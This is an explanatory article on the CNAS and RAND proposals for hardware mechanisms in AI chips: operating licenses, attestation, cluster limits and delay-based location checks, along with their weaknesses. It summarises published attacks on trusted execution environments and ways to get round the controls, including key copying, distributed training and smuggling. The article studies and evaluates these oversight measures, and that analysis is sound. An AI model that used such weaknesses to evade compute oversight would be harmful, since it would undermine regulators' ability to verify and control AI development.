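# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips: the CNAS and RAND proposals

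## What did CNAS and RAND propose, and why?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are security features in AI chips, or in the equipment around them, that carry out or support a policy on who may use the chips and for what. One such feature might stop a chip from working unless its owner holds a current license. Another might let the owner prove to an outsider how much computation a job took. In January 2024 two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, published separate proposals for building such features into the processors that companies use to train large AI models. Both proposals started from US export controls. The US government decides which foreign buyers may purchase the most powerful AI chips, but it has little way of knowing where the chips go afterwards.

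### The trouble with the export controls

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialized for training and running AI models. The chips discussed here are mostly in data centers, connected by the thousand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Very few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates the design and TSMC the fabrication, while ASML and a few other firms supply the machinery. Because chips are physical goods made by so few companies, a government that wants to influence who develops powerful AI can control them more easily than algorithms and data, which people can copy and send anywhere.

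The United States began to use this leverage in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules and extended the license requirement to many more countries. By default, BIS refuses licenses for China and approves them for most of the added countries, unless the buyer or its parent company is headquartered in a country such as China.

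The rules sort controlled items into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers the chips themselves. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the 2023 revision split it into one paragraph for the most powerful data center chips and another for less powerful ones that could still train large AI systems. Category 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain 3A090 chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

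Export controls govern the sale of a chip. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a follow-up paper CNAS published in December 2024, explains that after the sale, neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department has a reliable way to tell who holds the chip. It describes how a smuggler reportedly moved 2,400 AI chips to China. A Malaysian shell company ordered the chips from a reseller, and they went first to a data center in Malaysia, where inspectors would find them, and then to China. Exporters check their buyers against the Entity List, the US government's list of blacklisted organizations. But someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, whereas investigators may need years to expose one and get it onto the list.

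Because officials cannot see who uses the chips, they apply the controls to everyone in a given country, including harmless customers. CNAS adds that this burden grows as chips and algorithms improve, because developers then need less hardware, and less advanced hardware, to reach a given capability. A rule meant to keep that capability from certain users therefore has to cover more and more products.

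In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked the public for hardware-based technical solutions that could limit the training of large AI models with dangerous capabilities, and said it could then exempt chips with such features from the controls. Comments were due by December 18. CNAS released its report three weeks later, and RAND released its own ten days after that.

### Firmware, keys and signatures

Both proposals rely on a few common computer security tools, including firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. A manufacturer can change how a chip behaves by issuing new firmware, sometimes years after the sale. Nvidia did something similar in 2021, when it restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, suggests that a licensing check would probably be simpler to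 write than that restriction, because it would not have to identify what kind of work the chip is doing.

A private key is a secret number that belongs to one party, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or a single chip. It has a matching public key, which the owner can share freely. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the message came from the owner and that nobody has altered it since. Forging a signature without the private key is practically impossible.

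A digital signature lets two parties communicate through a third whom neither trusts. A regulator can sign a license and email it to the chip's owner, who loads it onto the chip but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. Manufacturers already use signatures to ensure that a chip runs only firmware they have approved. A chip can also send information back by signing a report about itself with its own private key. These methods work only if the private keys stay secret. As Petrie points out, chip owners who obtained the regulator's key could write themselves as many licenses as they liked.

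### The CNAS report

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes "on-chip governance," meaning secure mechanisms in chips or associated hardware through which governments could apply rules on AI and later adjust them. CNAS released the paper on January 8 with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank (CNAS, 2024).

Their first argument is that export controls, which have to be broad to be effective, hurt American chip firms, alienate AI developers and partner countries, and give foreign manufacturers a reason to remove American parts from their supply chains. Such controls are also hard to enforce, and smuggling was already under way. If a smuggled chip stopped working, or could do only limited things, the government could be less strict about sales and aim its rules at particular users and uses instead of whole countries.

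According to CNAS, much of the technology already exists, and chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features. Hardware in the iPhone keeps unauthorized apps off the device. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. Some companies already sell hardware with functions that a customer must license. CNAS proposes combining such features in a hardened security module, a protected part of every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip from running if its firmware were out of date or if its operating license, where the rules require one, had lapsed. CNAS stresses that none of this requires secret monitoring or a back door.

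These examples show that the components work commercially. They are weaker evidence that the components would work for export control, as the report acknowledges, because designers of commercial features do not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The features would need hardening first. The report estimates that leading firms could do this in 18 months to four years of dedicated work, starting when they commit engineers to it.

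The authors did not want governments to wait for the finished product. They propose a rollout in stages, each suited to a different level of risk:

- In the short term, manufacturers would add an early form of operating license through a firmware update, tied to the terms of the export license. This would be an extra precaution on exports already planned for places with a high risk of diversion.
- Next, they would make chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves lasting traces. That could be enough wherever inspectors can visit from time to time.
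- Later generations of chips would move toward full tamper-proofing, which would make visits less necessary.

CNAS says that even once the hardware mechanisms were fully developed, governments would still need to track who owns data center AI chips and to carry out inspections where the security of the chips required them.

Most of the recommendations are meant to get chip firms to develop the mechanisms themselves. The White House would issue an executive order creating a working group, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to get the mechanisms into all export-controlled data center AI chips. The Commerce Department would offer firms "advance export market commitments", modeled on contracts in which a government guarantees a market for a vaccine before anyone has developed it. If a firm built in a specified set of security features, the government might reward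 it with access to foreign buyers, either by promising not to extend controls to new countries or by relaxing its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. The attraction is that firms would pay for the research in the hope of recovering lost sales.

The bargain is clever but difficult to keep. The promise is worth most to chip firms in the markets where the US government trusts buyers least, which is also where the mechanisms would have to be strongest. O'Gara and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, concede that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before rolling back any controls, and would probably still want other layers of defense. They think it more feasible for the mechanisms to reduce the pressure to extend controls to more countries.

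NIST would also coordinate research outside the chip companies, for example on tamper-proof enclosures, which academic or commercial security labs could develop separately. The Commerce Department would grant export licenses flexibly, depending on the destination and the device's security features. The government's cybersecurity agency would run red-teaming programs, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, and pay rewards for reported flaws. The report suggests starting with a public prize for breaking the security features on current AI chips. This seems one of the report's more useful suggestions, since it would produce evidence early and would not depend on the rest of the program.

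Finally, the State and Commerce Departments would agree on policies and standards with allies, especially Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. CNAS reasons that only a few allied countries take part in making the most advanced chips, so only those few would have to cooperate for every such chip to carry the mechanisms. The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) doubts that this will last. He argues that unless every sufficiently powerful chip has the mechanism, an adversary will get its computing power from those that lack it. He also notes signs that China would start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024.

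### The RAND working paper

RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, an 81-page working paper by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues, on January 18, 2024. Its aim, given in the subtitle, is to develop technical solutions that would exempt items otherwise classified under 3A090 and 4A090, which is very close to the wording of the BIS request. The idea is that the government has less reason to restrict the sale of a chip if the chip cannot be used for the purpose the government fears.

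RAND's paper covers the export control objectives that hardware-enabled mechanisms could support, the threats they might face, the attacks that might defeat them and possible protections, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. It examines two mechanisms, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) identifies as offline licensing, which requires a chip to have a license to operate, and the fixed set, which restricts networking so that buyers cannot join chips into large clusters. *Safety Features* also reports RAND's conclusion that the mechanisms are possible in principle but may take several years to develop and deploy, which agrees with the slower end of the CNAS estimate.

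Rohlf, who read both proposals, thought their solutions similar, and Petrie credits both with proposing offline licensing, though he notes that they gave broad overviews and left the details of a specific licensing design to others. CNAS proposes broader uses for the hardware than RAND does. RAND asks a fairly narrow question, what would have to be true of a chip for the government to exempt it, and both of its mechanisms restrict use. CNAS proposes a general platform. It gives as much attention to verification, in which a chip's user proves something about a job without handing over the data, as to restricting use, and it considers future uses in domestic regulation and international agreements. Knight (2024), in the *Wired* article *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, reported that Fist described a rule under which a developer could deploy a model only after it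 had scored above a threshold on, for example, a safety evaluation. A government or an international regulator might issue the licenses. Such a rule would go far beyond catching smugglers and would give whoever issues the licenses far more power.

### A wider list of mechanisms

In August 2024, a workshop brought together researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, the RAND paper's first author, based their report on the workshop.

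They discuss four mechanisms. Offline licensing comes from the January proposals, and verifiable cluster configuration includes RAND's "fixed set" proposal. Verifiable training and inference, which builds partly on the CNAS report, would let a developer prove how much computation or which data a job used. Location verification would show where a chip is.

None of the four mechanisms would enforce every rule a government might want to set. A limit on cluster size, for instance, does not show which country a chip is in, and knowing the country does not reveal what the chip is computing. O'Gara and colleagues present the mechanisms as tools that governments and AI developers could later choose whether to use, and they list open research questions for each.

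Chip companies might want such tools for their own reasons. Customers have bought Nvidia's gaming processors in large numbers and connected them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip company could gain from a mechanism that restricted each product to its intended use. A company with that motive could adopt the mechanism before any law required it.

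## How would a chip check a license, prove its state or limit its use?

An operating license is a small signed file that allows one chip to do a certain amount of work. The security module CNAS proposes would check for this file and for current firmware, so owners would have to install a fix whenever somebody found a flaw.

O'Gara and colleagues, following RAND, divide a licensing system into the license, a meter that counts the chip's work, and a "throttling action" that stops or slows the chip when the license runs out. Intel already sells such a product, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licenses to unlock functions of a processor they own.

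### One license from issue to renewal

Petrie's 2024 design is the simplest version, since the whole procedure runs in firmware. It is a form of offline licensing, meaning that the chip can check its license without a network connection. A license would go through these steps:

1. The owner reads the chip's ID number and sends it to the regulator, by email if necessary.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a file containing the chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of work, and signs the file with its private key.
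3. The owner loads the file onto the chip. The firmware checks that the signature matches the regulator's public key, that the chip ID is its own, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance makes sense.
4. If everything matches, the firmware permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it displays an error and does no more computation until the owner supplies one.

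The chip ID keeps owners from using one license on multiple chips, and the rising license number means they can't reuse it on the same chip.

Petrie measures work in clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal timer, because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. His example license allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second.

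Rules on AI training usually count arithmetic operations instead. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. It performs about 1.04 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, so a license for that amount lasts a month. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A run of 10^26 operations would use up about 96,000 of these monthly licenses, enough for roughly 32,000 chips to run for three months. The meter on any one chip would not show that the chip was part of such a run, so the regulator would have to infer it from the number of licenses an owner requested or from other evidence.

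Petrie thinks Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, already has the features his design needs most. An Nvidia product brief describes secure boot, which blocks firmware the manufacturer has not signed, and rollback protection, which blocks a return to older versions. Rollback protection requires memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and the chip could use the same kind of memory to record license numbers. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Petrie acknowledges that he does not know how much of that memory is free, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each license used one bit and a chip had 100 free, a regulator could issue one license every 18 days over a five-year life. Longer licenses would use fewer bits, but a chip could keep running for longer after the regulator decided not to renew.

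The chip loses any unused part of its current allowance when it powers off. Because a license runs out with use and not on a date, owners could stockpile licenses to use if the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators could ask for signed proof that a chip had used its old licenses before sending new ones.

He estimated that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Because it is only firmware, customers could install it on chips they already own, if they could be induced to do so.

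### Thousands of checks on one chip

The firmware design has one main checkpoint, and anyone who gets past it can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into the circuitry of future chips. Each block would control a minor but necessary circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data, and would disable it without a valid license. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

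To prevent license reuse, each block generates a fresh 128-bit random number and sends it out through the chip's owner, rather than storing a record of old licenses. The regulator signs a license for that number, and the block accepts no other. The block's allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. Once a license raises it, each operation the block permits reduces it by one. The block checks licenses with a public key built into its wiring, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

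Petrie estimates that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. In one of his calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licenses per block per day, would need two billion licenses a day. Computers could handle nearly all of this automatically, but the chips would depend on regular contact with the regulator. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days at a time so that a network failure would not shut down a data center.

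A wired-in key also can't be changed once the chip is made. If a thief obtained the regulator's private key, the manufacturer could replace the matching public key in the firmware design by issuing an update, but nobody could replace it on existing chips with security blocks. As remedies, Petrie proposes giving different batches of chips different keys and requiring several parties to sign each license.

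The choice between the two designs depends mostly on how much physical tampering a government expects.

### Proving what a chip is running

A license lets a regulator send instructions to a chip. With remote attestation, the chip sends the regulator a signed report on its identity and the state of its software. The report usually comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter.

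At the factory, the chip receives or generates its own private key, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the matching public key. Later, when the chip loads a program, it computes a "measurement" of the code, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character. An outside verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and its measurements. The random number shows that the report is new.

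CNCF (2025), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes how a verifier in a cloud computing setup then checks the report. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from a trusted authority down to the key that signed the report. If the signature is valid, the verifier compares the measurements with those of approved software. A match shows that the machine loaded the approved version, but not that this version is free of bugs.

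To report how much computation it has done, the chip would add a meter reading to what it signs. O'Gara and colleagues suggest counting clock cycles or a similar indicator, ideally inside a TEE. For a run on 32,000 chips, an auditor would add up 32,000 signed totals without seeing the model or the data. But a developer could report honestly on most of a cluster and leave out the rest, so O'Gara and colleagues also want a way to verify the cluster's configuration.

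Claims about training data are harder to verify. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a developer trained a model on biological sequences, such as DNA. The two could agree on a program that searches for such sequences. The developer would run it on the data inside a TEE, which would release only the answer, a measurement of the program and a short fingerprint of the dataset. The regulator would learn the answer without reading the data, but would still need evidence that the developer trained the model on this dataset and no other. That evidence is hard to gather for large training runs, because the work is often split so that only some chips handle the input data. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open problem.

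Existing hardware can do part of this. The H100 can protect work on a single chip, and it has dedicated circuits to encrypt data passing between the chip and the server's main processor. Large training runs are spread over many chips, and O'Gara and colleagues say that protecting such jobs would probably require similar circuits on the direct links between the chips.

### Limiting particular kinds of work

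A license need not treat all work alike. Chips can count several types of activity separately, and a license could set a maximum for each. O'Gara and colleagues adapt a list from RAND of what a chip might count:

| What the chip counts | Work that the count reflects |
|---|---|
| Floating-point arithmetic | High-accuracy matrix multiplication, the core calculation in AI |
| Integer arithmetic | Faster matrix multiplication |
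| Transfers to and from memory | Handling of model weights, intermediate results and data |
| Transfers over fast links between chips | Training or running a model on many chips |
| Transfers to the server's main processor | Saving copies of a model, loading data, some distributed training |
| Energy or clock cycles | Overall use |

A license might allow plenty of arithmetic but few transfers between chips. The customer could then run models that fit on one chip but would struggle to train a large model across hundreds of chips. Modern chips already count many of these operations, and engineers use the counts to diagnose slow programs, but the chips lack a secure connection between the counts and licensed maximums. The maximums would also have to cover substitutes, because a cap on floating-point arithmetic alone would encourage people to use integers.

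RAND's fixed set is a blunter limit. The manufacturer would assemble a group of chips, often called a pod, that could exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything else. If someone attached another chip or changed the firmware, the chips would detect it and stop working.

Slow connections matter because companies usually train a large model by running many copies of it at once, each on different data. After every step, the copies exchange updates so that they stay identical. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has about 200 gigabytes (GB) of updates to exchange. At 900 GB per second, a typical speed for the fast links inside a server, the exchange takes about 0.2 seconds. At 1 GB per second, it takes 200 seconds. If the computation in each step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait for the exchange to finish, the slow link makes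 training about 20 times slower, so a three-month run would take about five years.

Running a finished model for users requires much less communication than training, because separate copies of the model don't need to exchange data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, needs on the order of 100 GB per second between groups of chips for training, but only about one megabyte (MB) per second for answering users. A limit between those two rates should therefore block training while still allowing the model to answer users.

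Chips fail regularly in large clusters, and they are hard to replace if the set is truly fixed. O'Gara and colleagues discuss an adjustable cap as an alternative. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of the others before exchanging data, and a regulator could raise or lower the number of chips allowed to connect.

### Training over slow connections

Training methods that need less communication between chips are the bigger threat to the fixed set. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Combining them every 500 steps instead of after every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 500.

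In the example above, this nearly removes the limit's effect. Five hundred steps of computation take 5,000 seconds, and one exchange at 1 GB per second adds 200, so the slow link makes training 4 percent slower instead of 20 times slower. A limit would have to be far tighter to slow this run down seriously. At 1 MB per second, each exchange would take more than two days, and training would be about 40 times slower.

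These methods have been tested on real hardware. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version in which the groups no longer wait for one another. A central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready, and models trained this way performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Google DeepMind (2026) reported using it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (about 0.25 to 0.6 GB per second), which is slower than the slow link in the example. The model was small compared with the largest systems. The team's physical experiments used on the order of a thousand chips, and the team also simulated failures in clusters of up to 2.4 million chips.

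RAND's own later paper, *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), finds that distributed training has matured rapidly since 2023 and could let Europe combine data centers that are individually too small for frontier work. If so, it could presumably also let someone combine a warehouse of separate pods.

A strict enough limit on traffic between servers may still work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one on two servers with four Nvidia A100 chips in total. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers, while text generation averaged about 10 KB per second and image generation peaked at around 700 KB per second. DiLoCo cut the training run's total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its periodic bursts still reached 150 to 200 MB per second, far above the proposed alarm threshold of 1 MB per second. If that threshold were a hard limit, transferring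 the 100 GB would take about 28 hours.

This is encouraging for small models and a basic form of DiLoCo. The experiments did not cover methods that spread the traffic out more evenly, or reinforcement learning, which mixes a little conventional training with a great deal of ordinary model use. The monitor was also software under the chip owner's control, which the paper calls trivially easy to fool. A fixed set of chips with an outside link of around 1 GB per second no longer looks like much of a barrier to large-scale training. A link limited to a few megabytes per second might be, but it would leave less room for legitimate uses, and loading a model onto the chips would exceed that limit. Advances in distributed training affect operating licenses and location checks less, because these do not depend on where the chips' traffic goes.

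### Measuring distance by delay

IAPS, the think tank that jointly released the CNAS report, prefers to locate a chip by measuring how long it takes to answer a message rather than by using GPS. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. Satellite signals are also unreliable inside data centers.

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds, or 5 each way, means that the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fiber, but no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond,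 so the chip is at most 1,500 km away over any link.

An owner can delay the chip's reply, but that only widens the circle in which the chip might be. The owner cannot make the calculated maximum distance shorter than the true distance, because that would require signing the challenge's random number before it arrived. IAPS suggests that regulators treat a chip that answers too slowly as possibly being in a forbidden country.

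This guarantee applies only to the maximum distance. Some systems estimate a chip's actual position by comparing typical internet delays to several landmarks. These estimates are easier to falsify, because an owner can slow some replies more than others or lease a private cable that is faster than the ordinary internet. IAPS cites one experiment in which added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Catching smugglers requires less precision, because the regulator only needs to know that the chip is outside certain countries.

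The landmark still has to be close. Internet traffic often takes roundabout routes, and IAPS gives the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai as about 356 milliseconds. By the fiber formula, that puts the maximum distance at 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth, so the measurement rules out no location. Chips near borders are also hard to verify. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the chip's answer arrived within one millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign. Using the speed of light in a vacuum would be stricter still, and IAPS expects that it might fail to clear honest owners more than half the time.

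Location checks probably need no new hardware. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports them, reports that prototypes already run on H100 chips and that Nvidia has called a software version "technically feasible to develop."

This method depends on the private key staying inside the chip. Suppose a smuggler leaves a small computer near the landmark and takes the chip abroad. Forwarding each challenge to the chip would add a detectable delay, but if the smuggler has copied the key onto the computer, it can sign the answer itself, and the landmark will record the chip as still nearby. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by physical peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

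## Can the mechanisms resist tampering and protect users?

All of these checks run on hardware that somebody else owns. The owner, who may be a government, can open the server, attach equipment and spend months trying to defeat them. Most commercial security features are meant for easier cases, such as a thief with a stolen phone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes RAND's 2024 paper on Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia designed the chip's security features for cloud companies whose customers share machines, and the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". RAND called for more research into keeping the mechanisms secure when an adversary has the chips.

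### Three kinds of setting

CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including a company that only wants to avoid a regulation. It distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and the defenses a chip needs depend on the setting.

In a minimally adversarial setting, the chips' owner has little reason to cheat and a lot to lose. One example is an American cloud company that has to report its large training runs. Signed firmware and a license check are probably enough in this case, because the company is unlikely to take its chips apart to avoid reporting those runs.

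A covertly adversarial owner would cheat if nobody would notice. An example might be a country that has agreed to limit its training runs and admits inspectors. Its chips should be tamper-evident, so that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find later.

Evidence of tampering doesn't deter an openly adversarial owner. Someone who buys smuggled chips in China has already broken the American rules, and no American inspector is going to visit and check the chips for marks. The chip therefore has to be tamper-proof, meaning that it keeps the attacker out or stops working when the attacker gets in.

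CNAS considers export control an especially promising early use of the mechanisms, but smuggled chips end up in the openly adversarial setting, where the defenses are least developed. CNAS therefore presents its early firmware license only as an extra precaution.

### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Remote attestation usually depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE). In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke several of the leading commercial versions.

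In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs). Security expert Bruce Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as cheap and simple. The attacker must attach a small device to the server's memory and have control of its operating system. After about three minutes' work, nobody can trust the Intel, AMD or Nvidia TEEs on that machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack could extract private signing keys, but that there was no evidence criminals had used it.

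The site also reported that AMD planned no fix because its TEE was never meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position. This is defensible for cloud computing because, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out, an attacker has to reach the machine, which is harder in a well-guarded data center. But a regulator can't rely on those guards when they work for an operator that may want to tamper with the chips. *TEE Anchor* also traces TEE.fail and a related attack to the way current processors encrypt memory, which manufacturers can correct only in new hardware.

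Two more attacks followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a low-cost device that takes minutes to install. They used it to forge the evidence that a machine running Intel's TEE for virtual machines is trustworthy. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's equivalent that requires no device. The attack lets whoever controls the server's management software read and change protected memory and produce valid attestation reports.

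These attacks target the server's main processor, not the AI chip, but they matter for AI chips because, by Ansari's account of RAND's paper, a TEE on the main processor verifies the H100's attestation reports. A developer who could forge the evidence might falsely claim to have run approved code, or to have done half as much computation as it did.

Another weakness would remain even with better memory encryption. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. The protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is, and the researchers found that a user could verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. None of the seven ways they tried of tying the attestation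 to the connection prevented this.

This flaw is less of a threat to a regulator than to a cloud customer, because a meter reading signed by a particular chip still comes from that chip, no matter who delivers it. But the finding confirms that attestation alone cannot show where a chip is, so a location check also needs the timing measurement.

Attestation from today's hardware is therefore reasonable evidence about a cooperative company but weak evidence about a hostile one. The attacks matter less for operating licenses, because a chip can check those in its own firmware or circuits without relying on the server's memory. But Ansari thinks well-funded private groups could use commercially available tools to corrupt a license check or the counter behind it. Based on experience with smartcards and payment terminals, he also doubts that Petrie's security blocks, at under 40,000 transistors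 each, have room for the usual defenses against such tools.

### Does a chip have to be tamper-proof?

Ansari divides attackers into commercial firms, well-funded private groups and states. Firms will mostly look for flaws in software and licensing rules, and existing techniques such as signed firmware can, in principle, address those flaws. States have laboratories that can rewire a chip or read out its secrets, but they would have to work on one chip at a time. A large training run needs thousands of chips, and Ansari considers it economically implausible to alter that many individually. He therefore proposes protections that make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and private groups, and that leave evidence when a state cheats.

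His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency combines records of declared material with inspections and remote surveillance so that a country that cheats is likely to get caught, though it cannot make misuse impossible.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and tampers with 10,000 of them to train a model in secret. Inspectors examine 30 chips chosen at random and can recognize any tampering. The probability that all 30 are clean is 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If the country tampers with only 1,000 chips, the inspectors need to examine about 300 for similar odds, since 0.99^300 is about 5 percent. The calculation assumes the country has declared all its chips, which is one reason CNAS wants governments to track who owns them.

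The argument depends on inspectors, so it suits an international agreement much better than preventing smuggling. It is also weaker because recent attacks are easier to repeat than the laboratory work Ansari has in mind. A device that takes minutes to install is practical for thousands of servers, and an attack that uses only software can spread to any number of machines without leaving a broken seal for an inspector to find.

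Rohlf compares the CNAS and RAND designs to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games. The comparison fits software flaws, because once one person finds a flaw, everyone else can use it. To address this, CNAS would have the security module check that the firmware is current, but that helps only if a firmware update can fix the flaw and the module itself still works.

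Full tamper-proofing is further off. In one design that Ansari reviews, a separate processor sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitors everything entering or leaving it. If sensors detect a break-in, the processor erases its secret keys and can blow tiny fuses to permanently disable the chip. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the monitoring would slow the chip. The designers expect that early versions may have to compromise on security, and that strong physical protection could take several years.

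Old chips will also remain in use for years after better ones come out. Ansari cites a CNAS estimate that the mechanisms would take four years after development to become widespread enough. Development itself would take 18 months to four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Even if chip firms had started the day CNAS published its report, the mechanisms would not be widespread enough until the middle of 2029 at the earliest.

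### Tampering before the sale

A state that finds altering chips one by one too laborious could try to interfere with their design or manufacture. Ansari thinks this is the more serious threat from states because a single hidden change could affect an entire production run.

A regulator might suspect that a chip's meter doesn't count all of the chip's computation, and a foreign buyer might suspect that the chip has an undisclosed off switch. Some researchers recommend publishing the design of the security module, which would let outsiders look for mistakes and hidden functions. Outsiders would still have to trust that the factory followed the published design.

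*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys possible attacks on chips from design through fabrication and the ways to check for them. (Withers also co-wrote the CNAS report.) The paper concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection and proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. Because manufacturers are secretive about their processes, neutral verification bodies would do some of the checking, and companies would share data in forms that protect trade secrets. Ilhan and colleagues hope that even geopolitical rivals could rely on such a system. The layered approach is sensible, but rivals would first have to agree on which verification bodies are neutral.

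Another option is to depend less on the chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, describes a system in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. Devices tapped into the data center's network collect the evidence, and separate hardware can rerun samples of the work. A few very simple devices handle the steps where security matters most. Guards and inspectors check that the equipment is installed and wired correctly, without having to examine the silicon. This avoids much of the manufacturing problem, but it requires physical access to the site, so it could do nothing about a smuggled chip.

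### What others could learn or do

A mechanism that the owner can't defeat also gives someone else information about the owner, and perhaps power over them.

The risk to users from location checks and attestation is mostly that they disclose information. A location check shows that a chip is within some distance of a server. Attestation can show which program a chip is running and how much work it has done. With these records, a regulator might notice that a company had begun a very large training run, even without seeing the model or its data. Ansari lists leaks of commercial and strategic secrets among the dangers, and argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

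Operating licenses create a problem by giving whoever issues them the power to stop the chips. With offline licensing, a hacker has no "off" command to send, because a chip runs until its license is used up. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, the chip then drops to 1 percent of its normal performance. But if a hacker disabled the licensing office for longer than the licenses lasted, every chip that depended on that office would stop or slow down.

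A government could do the same thing deliberately. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disabling, because it would give the few countries that produce chips, above all the United States, control over other countries' infrastructure. He notes that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. Some researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but nobody has worked out a detailed design. Such a system would be hard to get right, because any government with a veto could use it to protect its own smugglers.

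Location checks can become a form of remote disabling. Under "region locking", which Ansari also describes, a chip stops working if it cannot verify its location. A network fault could then shut down an honest customer's chips, whereas without the lock a failed check gives an export official a reason to investigate.

CNAS answers such objections by saying that the mechanisms need no secret monitoring or back doors, because users would make verifiable claims about their own work. It also says the mechanisms would mainly apply to data center chips.

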